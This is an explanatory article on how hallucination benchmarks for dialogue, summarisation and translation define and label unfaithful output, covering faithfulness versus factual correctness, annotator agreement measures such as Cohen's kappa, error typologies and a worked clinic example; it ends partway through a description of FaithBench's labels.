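# What hallucination benchmarks for dialogue, summarisation and translation count as unfaithful output

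## What these benchmarks test and how agreement is measured

In work on summarisation, translation and document-based conversation, a language model hallucinates when it produces text that its source does not support. The source is the text the model works from, such as a news article, an encyclopedia passage or a sentence in another language. An output is faithful if the source supports it, even if it is false. A hallucination benchmark combines a set of sources and tasks with a procedure for labelling the outputs and turning the labels into a score. Researchers broadly agree on this outline, but they disagree about what counts as support and which text is the source.

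### Three tasks and their sources

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system talks with a person while drawing on a reference text. The dataset Wizard of Wikipedia pairs a "seeker", who wants to learn about a topic, with a "wizard", who answers with the help of a Wikipedia snippet, typically one sentence. For *FAITHDIAL*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rewrite these conversations so that the wizard, now playing a bot, kept to the snippet. They judge faithfulness against the snippet alone. An utterance is faithful if one or more statements in the snippet entail it, meaning that the statements cannot all be true while the utterance is false.

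That choice leaves out what the two speakers have already told each other. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses FaithDial but instructs an LLM judge (a large language model that labels outputs) to accept any claim supported by either the snippet or the earlier conversation. In one FaithDial conversation, for example, the seeker admits to being terrified of sharks, while the snippet only describes what surfing is. A reply that mentions the fear is supported by the conversation but not by the snippet.

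Summarisation has a more obvious source, the document being summarised. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses BBC articles and one-sentence summaries of them. It counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the article does not support, but allows paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the article.

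In translation, the source is the sentence to be translated. For *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) asked professional translators to annotate the output of NLLB-200, Meta's multilingual translation model, in 18 language directions. *HalOmi* defines hallucinations as translations containing information "completely unrelated to the input", which is much narrower than counting any unsupported span. It labels omissions, where part of the input is missing from the translation, separately.

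These tasks also differ in how much of the source an output should keep. A translation should keep all of it, so anything missing is a possible error. A one-sentence summary has to drop most of the article. A good conversational reply may need greetings, questions and sympathy that no encyclopedia passage could support. A labelling rule that works for one task can therefore give odd results on another.

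### Support, contradiction and neutrality

Many benchmarks compare output with its source using concepts from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presents a well-known collection of about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false (contradiction).

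Carried over to hallucination, the source is the premise and the output, or a single claim in it, is the hypothesis. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the relations in logical notation, with R for the reference text and c for a claim:

- R ⊨ c: the text gives sufficient evidence for the claim (support).
- R ⊨ ¬c: the text contradicts the claim (contradiction).
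- Neither holds: the text leaves the claim open (neutrality).

"Not supported" is a weaker condition than "contradicted" because it also covers every neutral claim. Belikova and Rykov (2026) make this distinction in *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, and call the neutral case "undetermined".

Most benchmarks need two labels, faithful and unfaithful, so neutral claims, which the source neither entails nor contradicts, have to go under one or the other. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe faithful content as content that the source entails, which makes neutral claims unfaithful along with contradictions. The wording of a definition can decide this almost by accident. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses "intrinsic" in its title, which usually means contradicting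 the source. But its prompts define a hallucination as a hypothesis that the source does not logically support, which taken literally covers neutral additions too. Entailment, contradiction and neutrality may also be too few categories. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave annotators four labels for each sentence: Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned and Supplementary. Supplementary counts as faithful, although it is separate from Supported.

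Natural language inference uses a looser notion of entailment than formal logic does. A premise entails a hypothesis if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true, and the caption writers could use what they knew about the world. FaithDial's written definition requires logical consequence, but its annotators were reading a snippet and presumably applied something closer to the ordinary reader's standard.

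Whether two texts contradict each other also depends on whether we assume they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same event and are neutral if they are not. If we always assumed a shared event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would contradict one about a sandwich for lunch. Captions of a single photograph mostly avoid this problem, as do summaries and translations, which are supposed to describe the same events as their source. A conversational reply is freer to change the subject, and when it does, it is less clear whether a mismatch is a contradiction.

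### Two things called a hallucination benchmark

Huang and colleagues divide hallucination benchmarks into evaluation benchmarks, which measure how much a model hallucinates, and detection benchmarks, which measure how well a detector finds hallucinations in existing text.

In an evaluation benchmark, each model writes its own responses to a fixed set of prompts. A person or program then labels the responses, and the score is usually the share with hallucinations, so lower is better. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) starts conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and requires the model to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program searches the web, opens the cited documents and checks whether they support what the model wrote. The best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate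 of about 30%.

A detection benchmark fixes the outputs as well, and each comes with a gold label, the answer that the benchmark treats as correct. The detector under test labels the same outputs, and the score measures how well the two sets of labels match. In TRIVIA+, a detection benchmark by Chen and colleagues, models answer questions from supplied documents. An LLM judge reached a precision of 0.60 (60% of the answers it flagged were unfaithful) and a recall of 0.82 (it caught 82% of the unfaithful ones). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.69. Another common measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated output a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets.

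The share of hallucinations in a detection benchmark does not show how often a model hallucinates, because it depends at least partly on how the designers built the test. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated, but Chen and colleagues chose questions on which one model's answer had little word overlap with the reference answer, in order to collect more errors. Dale and colleagues likewise favoured translations that existing detectors had scored as suspicious, because strong translation models rarely hallucinate. The pipeline in *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for conversations about Korean finance, generates faithful conversations and then injects errors into them.

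The two kinds of benchmark overlap, because an evaluation benchmark needs a way to label outputs, and that is often a detector. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) trains detectors on artificial hallucinations, then reports hallucination rates for five language models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. FaithDial's conversations can train both dialogue systems and a "critic" that flags unfaithful replies.

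When a detector supplies the labels, its errors can change the reported rate substantially. Suppose 35 of 100 outputs are unfaithful and the detector has the same precision and recall as the LLM judge on TRIVIA+. It finds about 29 of the 35 but also flags about 19 faithful outputs. The reported rate is then about 48%, although the true rate is 35%.

Detector scores also depend on the test. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes the detector and benchmark together, since the benchmark fixes the examples, the unit being labelled, what the labels mean and the metric. The evidence so far fits this. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Halluverse-M^3* that models detected hallucinations more easily in question answering than in dialogue summaries. Li and colleagues found that a detector's effectiveness varied with the task and with the model that wrote the outputs.

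### Measuring agreement between annotators

Both kinds of benchmark depend on someone's judgement that an output is unfaithful. Researchers check how stable these judgements are by giving the same outputs to two or more annotators and comparing their labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which the annotators gave the same label. However, two annotators who label nearly everything faithful will agree most of the time even if they never read the source.

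Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

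Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 outputs as follows.

| | B: unfaithful | B: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unfaithful | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: faithful | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 80 = 90 outputs, so p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement, p_e, is how often they would agree if each annotator assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Both would choose "unfaithful" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and "faithful" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so p_e is 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

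The same raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how evenly the labels are balanced. Valjakka and colleagues had two people label 300 answers to general-knowledge questions as hallucinated or not. They agreed on 271 (90.3%), almost the same rate as A and B, but kappa was 0.81. A little under half of the answers in the full study were hallucinated, so chance agreement was about 0.50. If A and B had agreed on 90 faithful outputs and no unfaithful ones, with their 10 disagreements still split 5 and 5, their kappa would have been slightly below zero.

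Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It appears when one outcome is very common or when an annotator strongly favours one label, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains. Critics also object to the formula's model of chance. Real annotators do not label at random, and those who agree that most outputs are faithful may simply be right, a point *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes against kappa. But a benchmark about hallucinations needs agreement on the unfaithful outputs, and when these are rare, raw agreement can be high even if annotators disagree about them. It is therefore sensible to read kappa alongside raw agreement and the share of each label, and to be wary of comparing kappas from datasets with very different shares.

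Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Bowman and colleagues used it to check their caption pairs, with five labels per pair, and found a kappa of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Neutral was the least reliable category, and benchmarks also differ most in how they treat it. In one example, the premise describes a smiling woman in a costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three of the five labels were neutral, one was entailment and one was contradiction. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales.

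Annotators can agree on a label that is wrong. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, the agreement of annotators with each other, from validity, their agreement with a trusted standard. Hallucination benchmarks rarely have a trusted standard apart from their own guidelines. If two teams annotate the same output, one under guidelines that count every unsupported addition as an error and the other under guidelines that allow true additions, kappa can be high within each team even though the teams give the output opposite labels.

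### The clinic example

A short invented source is enough to show where such guidelines part ways:

> The Leeds clinic opened in 2019. It treats about 400 patients a month.

It can serve as the knowledge passage for a conversation, as a very short article to summarise, or as a text to translate, with the translations given here in English. Consider six outputs:

- (a) "The clinic opened in 2017."
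- (b) "The clinic is in the north of England."
- (c) "The clinic treats nearly 5,000 patients a year."
- (d) "I love hearing about new clinics!"
- (e) "The Leeds clinic opened in 2019", and nothing more.
- (f) "A charity runs the clinic."

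## Contradicting the source, adding to it, and being wrong about the world

The clinic text gives the opening year as 2019, so it contradicts output (a), "The clinic opened in 2017". It has nothing on who runs the clinic, so output (f), "A charity runs the clinic", is unsupported but may well be true. Output (a) is an error under almost any rule. A benchmark that requires support from the source would also count (f) as an error, while one that tests for truth in the world would do so only if (f) is false.

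### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

The usual names for the two kinds come from Maynez and colleagues' study of BBC summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, while an extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader could not infer from it. One article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and will probably face Sadiq Khan. A system's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This hallucination is intrinsic because Khan and the office of mayor both appear in the article, but nothing there confirms that he ever held the office. The journalist's own summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the date is an extrinsic hallucination because the year does not appear in the article.

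Later work tends to use "intrinsic" for contradictions, which does not quite match the definition Maynez and colleagues use. If an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of President, without connecting them, they would class "President Obama" in a summary as intrinsic, although the article does not contradict it and it was true at the time. Conversely, output (a) contradicts the clinic text, but an annotator who asks where the material came from could call it extrinsic, because the year 2017 appears nowhere in that text. If intrinsic means contradicting the source, (a) is intrinsic and (f) is extrinsic.

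To find out how common each kind was, Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from summarisation systems of the time and one from the journalist who wrote the article. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries against its article, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each span intrinsic or extrinsic. They were told to ignore other aspects of the summary's quality. A summary counted as containing one kind only if at least one word in it had that label from all three annotators. Fleiss's kappa for the word labels was between 0.67 and 0.73.

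The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each writer. The last column comes from a second round of annotation.

| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, but summary true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.2 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 3.4 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 6.6 |
| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

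Additions far outnumber misrepresentations in every row, and the journalists made more additions than any of the four systems. This is because the BBC "summary" is really the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. A benchmark that treats every unsupported span as an error would therefore fail about three-quarters of the human summaries.

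### How many additions are true

In the second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to judge whether each hallucinated system summary was true. They did not check the journalists' summaries, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be factual. BertS2S was the only one of the four systems built on a pretrained language model. Of its summaries, 64.1% contained an extrinsic hallucination, and all three annotators judged about a tenth of those (6.6% of all its summaries) to be true. For the other systems, between 3% and 7% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations were judged true.

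These shares are small, but they change which system looks best. PTGen, which can copy words straight from the article, had slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BertS2S (63.3% against 64.1%). If true summaries are not counted, BertS2S has the lower rate, at 57.5% against 61.1% for PTGen.

A year later, a different way of counting gave a much higher share of true additions. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) studied 800 summaries of BBC articles written by BART, a stronger pretrained system. They labelled all 2,838 entities in the summaries, such as people, places, dates and numbers. The article supported 1,921 of these and the summary misrepresented 55. The other 862 were additions, and about half of them were true (441, against 421 false), even though the annotators counted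 an entity as false when they could find nothing online to settle the matter.

Part of the gap between one in ten and one in two probably comes from the unit being judged. When annotators judge a whole summary, one false detail makes it count as false, even if its other additions are true. In the mayoral example, one system gave the correct year, 2016, but also invented an MP called "Zac Goldwin", so its summary was false. If every summary contained two additions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, only a quarter of the summaries would be wholly true. But BART was also a better system, and neither study separates the two effects. These figures don't measure how often current models' additions are true.

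### Two criteria and the case that separates them

Valjakka and colleagues write the two standards as formulas. An answer a gets the value 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is not, given a reference text R:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \text{ if, for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\ R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \text{ if, for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\ R \models \neg c \ \text{ or } \ (c \text{ is specific and false})$$

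An answer fails the first criterion, faithfulness, if it makes even one unsupported claim. It fails the second, factual correctness, only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood, such as a wrong name, date or number. A vague or evasive answer can be useless and still pass the second test, as "I am not sure" does.

They compare the criteria on four cases. Take the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference answer.

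| Case | Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone | "Paris" | passes | passes |
| Correct answer, false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | fails | fails |
| Wrong answer | "Lyon" | fails | fails |
| Correct answer, true detail | "Paris, on the Seine" | fails | passes |

Only the last case separates them. The river is not in the reference, so the answer is unfaithful, but nothing in it is false.

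Taken literally, the formulas also give different results in a fifth case, where the reference is wrong and the answer repeats the error. The answer is then faithful but contains a specific falsehood. This hardly arises in the study, because the annotators treated the reference as their main evidence and looked elsewhere only when it did not settle a claim. It matters more for summaries, since a summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is faithful but false.

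Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the fourth case matters in practice by having three small language models each answer 300 questions from three existing datasets. A human annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support. Another limited the term to contradictions and specific falsehoods, and told the judge that correct details missing from the reference are acceptable.

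Of Mistral-7B's 300 answers, GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt flagged 144 that the human had passed and missed none that the human had flagged. Its kappa with the human was 0.02, about what chance would give. With the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 17, and kappa rose to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed on the same answers (0.69 to 0.71), apparently because it had applied the faithfulness prompt less strictly than GPT-5.4. But Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, became too lenient under the second prompt, and its agreement with the human fell on two of the three sets of answers.

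The second prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. So Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each criterion and gave all four to GPT-5-mini. These are its kappas with the human labels over all 900 answers:

| Criterion in the prompt | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

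Most of the difference came from the criterion. In a further test, removing the extra details from answers cut the false-positive rate under the faithfulness prompt from 53% to 23%, which also suggests that true additions were a main cause of the false positives.

These results concern question answering, where the reference is a short answer that the model never saw. Almost any full sentence goes beyond a one-word reference, so true additions are bound to be common. In news summarisation, the model is asked to work from a long article, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the right target there. Their false positives also count as errors only because the human annotator labelled for factual correctness, and many of those verdicts would have been right if the labels had been for faithfulness.

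### Finer lists of error types

Classifying errors as contradictions or additions does not show what went wrong inside a sentence. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) divides errors into seven types and illustrates them with a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak.

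- **Relation error:** the verb is wrong, as in "rejected" for "approved".
- **Entity error:** the sentence is about the wrong thing, such as the COVID-19 vaccine in place of the Ebola vaccine.
- **Circumstance error:** a time, place or similar detail is wrong, as in approval "in 2014".
- **Coreference error:** a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing.
- **Discourse link error:** the order of events or the causal link between statements is wrong.
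- **Out-of-article error:** the information is not in the article, as in a claim that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.
- **Grammatical error:** the sentence is too garbled to check.

Out-of-article errors are the same as extrinsic hallucinations. The first five types are mostly subtypes of intrinsic hallucination, and garbled sentences fit neither category. Pagnoni and colleagues use the word "factual" throughout, but they check summaries against the article alone. They therefore measure faithfulness, in the terms used so far, and count information missing from the article as an error even when it is true.

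Crowd workers applied the list to 2,250 summaries from systems of the time. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories, while out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in the one-sentence BBC summaries. This difference helps explain why a detector can do well on one dataset and badly on another. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was best at detecting the group of errors that includes out-of-article ones, since invented material tends to introduce new words. It didn't help detect relation, entity and circumstance errors, where most of the words can be right.

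Conversations need some further types. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TofuEval*, had five language models summarise interviews and city council meetings, each time with a particular topic in mind. Linguists then checked nearly 4,000 summary sentences, accepting anything that the transcript stated or implied. Their error types include additions and contradictions, but also these:

- **Opinion stated as fact:** a summary asserted that airlines had "forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one speaker's view.
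- **Tense or modality error:** a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when the ruling only could allow it.
- **Reasoning error:** three carmakers were to cut 300,000 jobs, although the figures in the transcript add up to 100,000.
- **Mis-referencing:** a summary described the current fleet as over budget, when the speaker meant its replacement.

An opinion stated as fact is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. The transcript does not contradict the claim about the airlines, so the claim is neutral in terms of entailment and looks like an addition, which would make it extrinsic. But the model added nothing from outside the transcript. It dropped the words that marked the claim as someone's opinion, so the error is intrinsic in the original sense of the term, which covers source material that the summary misrepresents. Two benchmarks that both report "intrinsic" and "extrinsic"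 rates could therefore classify this sentence differently.

Using the type labels, Tang and colleagues also found that detectors were fairly good at spotting additions, perhaps because these contain unfamiliar names and events, but worse at most other types of error. Additions were especially common when the requested topic was marginal, meaning it barely came up in the conversation. This is consistent with GPT-4's results on the interviews, where its balanced accuracy was 80% for marginal topics but only 65% for main topics. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences, so guessing would give 50%.

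Longer lists of error types have drawbacks. In FRANK, three crowd workers annotated each sentence, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.58 on whether it contained an error. When all three agreed that it did, their kappa on the type was only 0.39. Some types are also too rare to analyse separately. *FRSUM* (2022), a study of how to make summarisers more faithful, merged the coreference, discourse link and grammatical types into "other" because they seldom appeared in generated summaries. Nor does an error's type show how much harm it does. Tang and colleagues note that their evaluation treats all errors as equally severe, so "begin" for "resume" in a sentence about a trial counts as much as 200,000 extra job losses.

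### A benchmark of true and false additions

Neither of these lists separates true additions from false ones, but FHSumBench does. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built it from news summaries that annotators had already checked. To make an addition, a program found an entity in a summary and attached a short description from Wikidata, a public database. It used the right description for a true addition and a description of something else for a false one. One summary about a murder case calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom" in the true version and "a city in America" in the false one. The benchmark has 1,336 summaries, divided roughly equally between true additions, false additions and no addition.

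To sort the summaries into these three groups, an LLM judge has to decide both whether the article supports the summary and whether the summary is true. Judges did this poorly. The best judge using the article and its own knowledge had an average F1 of 0.47 across the groups, and the best one with retrieved evidence reached 0.50, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Judges had the most trouble with true additions. Qi and colleagues examined 30 errors by GPT-4o and found that in 19 of them it had labelled a summary as free of hallucination, either because it relied on its own knowledge or because it treated the added information as coming from the article.

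These judges let true additions through, whereas the judges Valjakka and colleagues tested flagged them too readily. The two results may not conflict, because the tasks, prompts and gold labels differ. An unmentioned fact is much easier to notice beside a one-word reference than beside a news article. A judge that accepts "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" is also wrong under FHSumBench's labels but would be right under the factual-correctness criterion.

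The additions in FHSumBench are also rather artificial. Nearly all are descriptive phrases after a name, and many are the sort of common knowledge that some guidelines allow freely in summaries. The benchmark leaves out summaries that are faithful but false, because Qi and colleagues assume the news articles are correct.

### Should a true addition count as an error?

The case for counting it is that someone who asks for a summary of a document wants to know what is in that document. Suppose a council officer reads (f) in a summary of the clinic's own statement and writes in a report that the clinic says a charity runs it. A charity may run it, but the clinic never said so, and the officer has misquoted it. Pagnoni and colleagues likewise hold that a summary should contain only information a reader can deduce from the original.

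Faithfulness is also easier to check. The annotator needs only the source, whereas judging truth means searching for evidence that may not exist. One automatic fact-checker that Qi and colleagues tested found relevant knowledge for only 55% of the entities in their benchmark. Additions are also risky, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell a true addition from a false one. In the older systems, between half and nine-tenths of additions were false, depending on the method of counting. This argument weakens as models become more accurate, but the argument about misquotation holds even if every addition is true.

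But readers may want the additions. Maynez and colleagues argue that people naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarise, and that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. They consider hallucinations "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are true. Cao and colleagues give an example in which the article refers only to "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The longer version is better for a reader who has not followed European politics. A strict rule would penalise it and put it in the same category as a wrong title. As the BBC figures show, such a rule would also penalise journalists for adding background, which is part of their job.

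Some of this dispute is about what "hallucination" means. Maynez and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both want to allow true additions but still call them hallucinations, because they use the term to describe where content came from, not whether it is a fault. Pagnoni and colleagues define information from outside the article as an error. A paper that reports a hallucination rate without explaining which meaning it uses can easily mislead readers.

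The remaining disagreement is about how the output will be used. If readers will treat it as a record of the source, as with minutes or a medical summary, the case for counting true additions as errors seems stronger. If they mainly want to understand the subject, a true addition such as Juncker's job title seems harmless. A benchmark designer usually cannot know which readers a model will serve. Labelling support and truth separately, as Maynez and colleagues did, takes more work than using a single "hallucinated" label, but it lets others apply either rule afterwards.

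### A single definition

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all these usages under one definition. In their opening example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general-knowledge questions might not, because it is true.

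Under their definition, whoever designs an evaluation must first specify three things:

- a reference world, which settles what counts as true and may be a document, a database or the real world
- a view, meaning the part of that world the model can see
- a conflict policy, which decides what prevails when sources disagree

Every claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In the Holmes example, the reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world and takes precedence over outside knowledge, but not if the real world takes precedence.

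This deals well with contradictions. With the clinic text as the reference world, (a) is false and therefore a hallucination. We can't tell from the text who runs the clinic, so the natural verdict on (f) is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues specify that a claim nobody can evaluate should not automatically count as a hallucination. On that reading, (f) is acceptable even if it is false in the real world, and most of the extrinsic hallucinations in the BBC study would no longer count as hallucinations. Yet in their summarisation example, Liu and colleagues describe the source article as a "complete and authoritative" account. One could conclude that anything a complete account leaves out did not happen, which would make (f) false. With the real world as the reference, (f) is a hallucination only if no charity runs the clinic.

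The single definition therefore does not settle the dispute over true additions, because benchmark designers must still choose a reference world and decide how to treat unknown claims. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and mainly ask designers to state their choices. That would still be an improvement, since two benchmarks with different stated reference worlds would at least not appear to measure the same thing.

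The verdicts on the two clinic outputs are as follows.

| Standard | (a) "The clinic opened in 2017." | (f) "A charity runs the clinic." |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the source | contradiction (intrinsic) | addition (extrinsic) |
| Faithfulness | fails | fails |
| Factual correctness | fails | passes if true, fails if false |
| Finer error type | circumstance error or contradiction | out-of-article error or extrinsic information |
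| Single definition, clinic text as reference world | hallucination | unknown, unless the text counts as complete |

Output (a) fails by every standard, although a translation benchmark may class a wrong date as an ordinary mistranslation and reserve "hallucination" for more serious errors. Whether output (f) is factually correct depends on a fact about the clinic that is not in the source.

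## How much inference and outside knowledge a summary may use

Outputs (b) and (c) are harder to judge than a wrong date or an unsupported mention of a charity. The clinic text does not mention the north of England, but anyone who knows where Leeds is can infer (b) from "the Leeds clinic". The text gives no annual figure either, but 400 patients a month is 4,800 a year, which is nearly 5,000. Most guidelines for summaries allow some inference, but they often don't specify how much, or which outside facts a reader may use to make it.

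Neither step is certain. Kent, in the south-east, also has a Leeds. The arithmetic in (c) assumes that the monthly number is steady and that no patient comes back. Someone who attends every month adds twelve to the 4,800 but is only one patient, so if nearly all patients did this, the clinic might treat only a few hundred people a year. Most readers would probably still accept both outputs, because they draw likely conclusions from a text without demanding proof.

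Summaries that rely on specialist knowledge are harder to label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a news story about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. The story reports that in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and that he had six of them by 1986. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times, which is correct because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. A golf fan might not notice the inference, but someone who has never followed golf would not find the six wins in the story. Two annotators could therefore give the sentence opposite labels without either of them misreading anything.

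### A separate label for outside knowledge

*CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) was an early attempt to deal with this. Two annotators read 600 summaries of BBC, CNN and Daily Mail articles, generated by BART and a newer pretrained system, PEGASUS. They could mark a span as an intrinsic error, an extrinsic error or "world knowledge". A span that the article did not cover counted as world knowledge if Wikipedia confirmed it and as an extrinsic error if not.

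The guidelines illustrate this with an article about Khalil Dale, an aid worker whom kidnappers seized in Quetta. In the summary, "Islamist militants" kill a British aid worker in Pakistan. The guidelines mark "Pakistan" as world knowledge, because Quetta is a Pakistani city, and "Islamist militants" as an extrinsic error. They leave "British" unmarked, although the article never gives Dale's nationality and a reader has to infer it from his birth in York, his home in Dumfries and the UK government's help with the negotiations. Knowing that York is in Britain is world knowledge too, but presumably it seemed too obvious to mark.

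Agreement between annotators (Fleiss's kappa) was only 0.35 for the BBC summaries and 0.45 for the others. These figures cover all the labels together, so they don't show whether the world knowledge label was the difficult one. The systems often gave a higher probability to the first word of a true addition than to the first word of an extrinsic error, which is some evidence that world knowledge differs from error. In one football summary, BART gave a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne" (in "Wayne Rooney") and 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", an opponent the article did not support.

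### Inferences the speakers never voiced

Conversations leave more unstated than news articles do, because people don't tell each other what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes a chat in which Greg has to work late and asks Betsy to pick up Johnny. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son", which is plausible, but neither of them says so. The paper calls this a "circumstantial inference", meaning one based on indirect evidence in the conversation.

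Two linguists in the study marked unsupported spans in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller language model, and a third sorted the errors into types. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the two models' errors but only 1% of BART's. More than half of the errors from older systems were logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation. These rates describe models from 2023, but the shift matters for benchmarks because a larger share of the remaining errors was open to dispute as plain mistakes became rarer.

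Some of these inferences are weaker than they seem. In another chat, Peyton asks Cameron for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." In the summary, Peyton is Cameron's daughter, which Ferracane and colleagues find plausible because of the word "honey". But Greg also calls Betsy "honey", which suggests that they are a couple, and Cameron and Peyton could be a couple too.

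How much an unsupported inference matters depends on the setting. A wrong guess about a family is usually harmless, but Ferracane and colleagues warn that inferring diabetes from a patient's talk about blood sugar could have serious consequences. They also found summaries from the two language models harder to check automatically than those from older systems. With a prompt that simply asked whether a summary was consistent, ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 73% on the older systems' summaries and 60% on the language models'. Adding a few examples and using a separate prompt for each type of error raised the 60% to 70%.

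The study is not entirely consistent about common knowledge. Its instructions allow additions that are common knowledge or logical inferences, but one of its listed errors is a summary that names "Joe Biden" when the speaker said only "Biden".

### FaithBench and its middle labels

The same addition appears among the acceptable examples in the guidelines of Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*. Their benchmark has four labels:

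- **Consistent:** the passage supports the content.
- **Benign:** the content is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Questionable:** people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.
- **Unwanted:** it is a clear hallucination and not benign. Either the passage contradicts it, or it is neither factual nor something a reader could infer.

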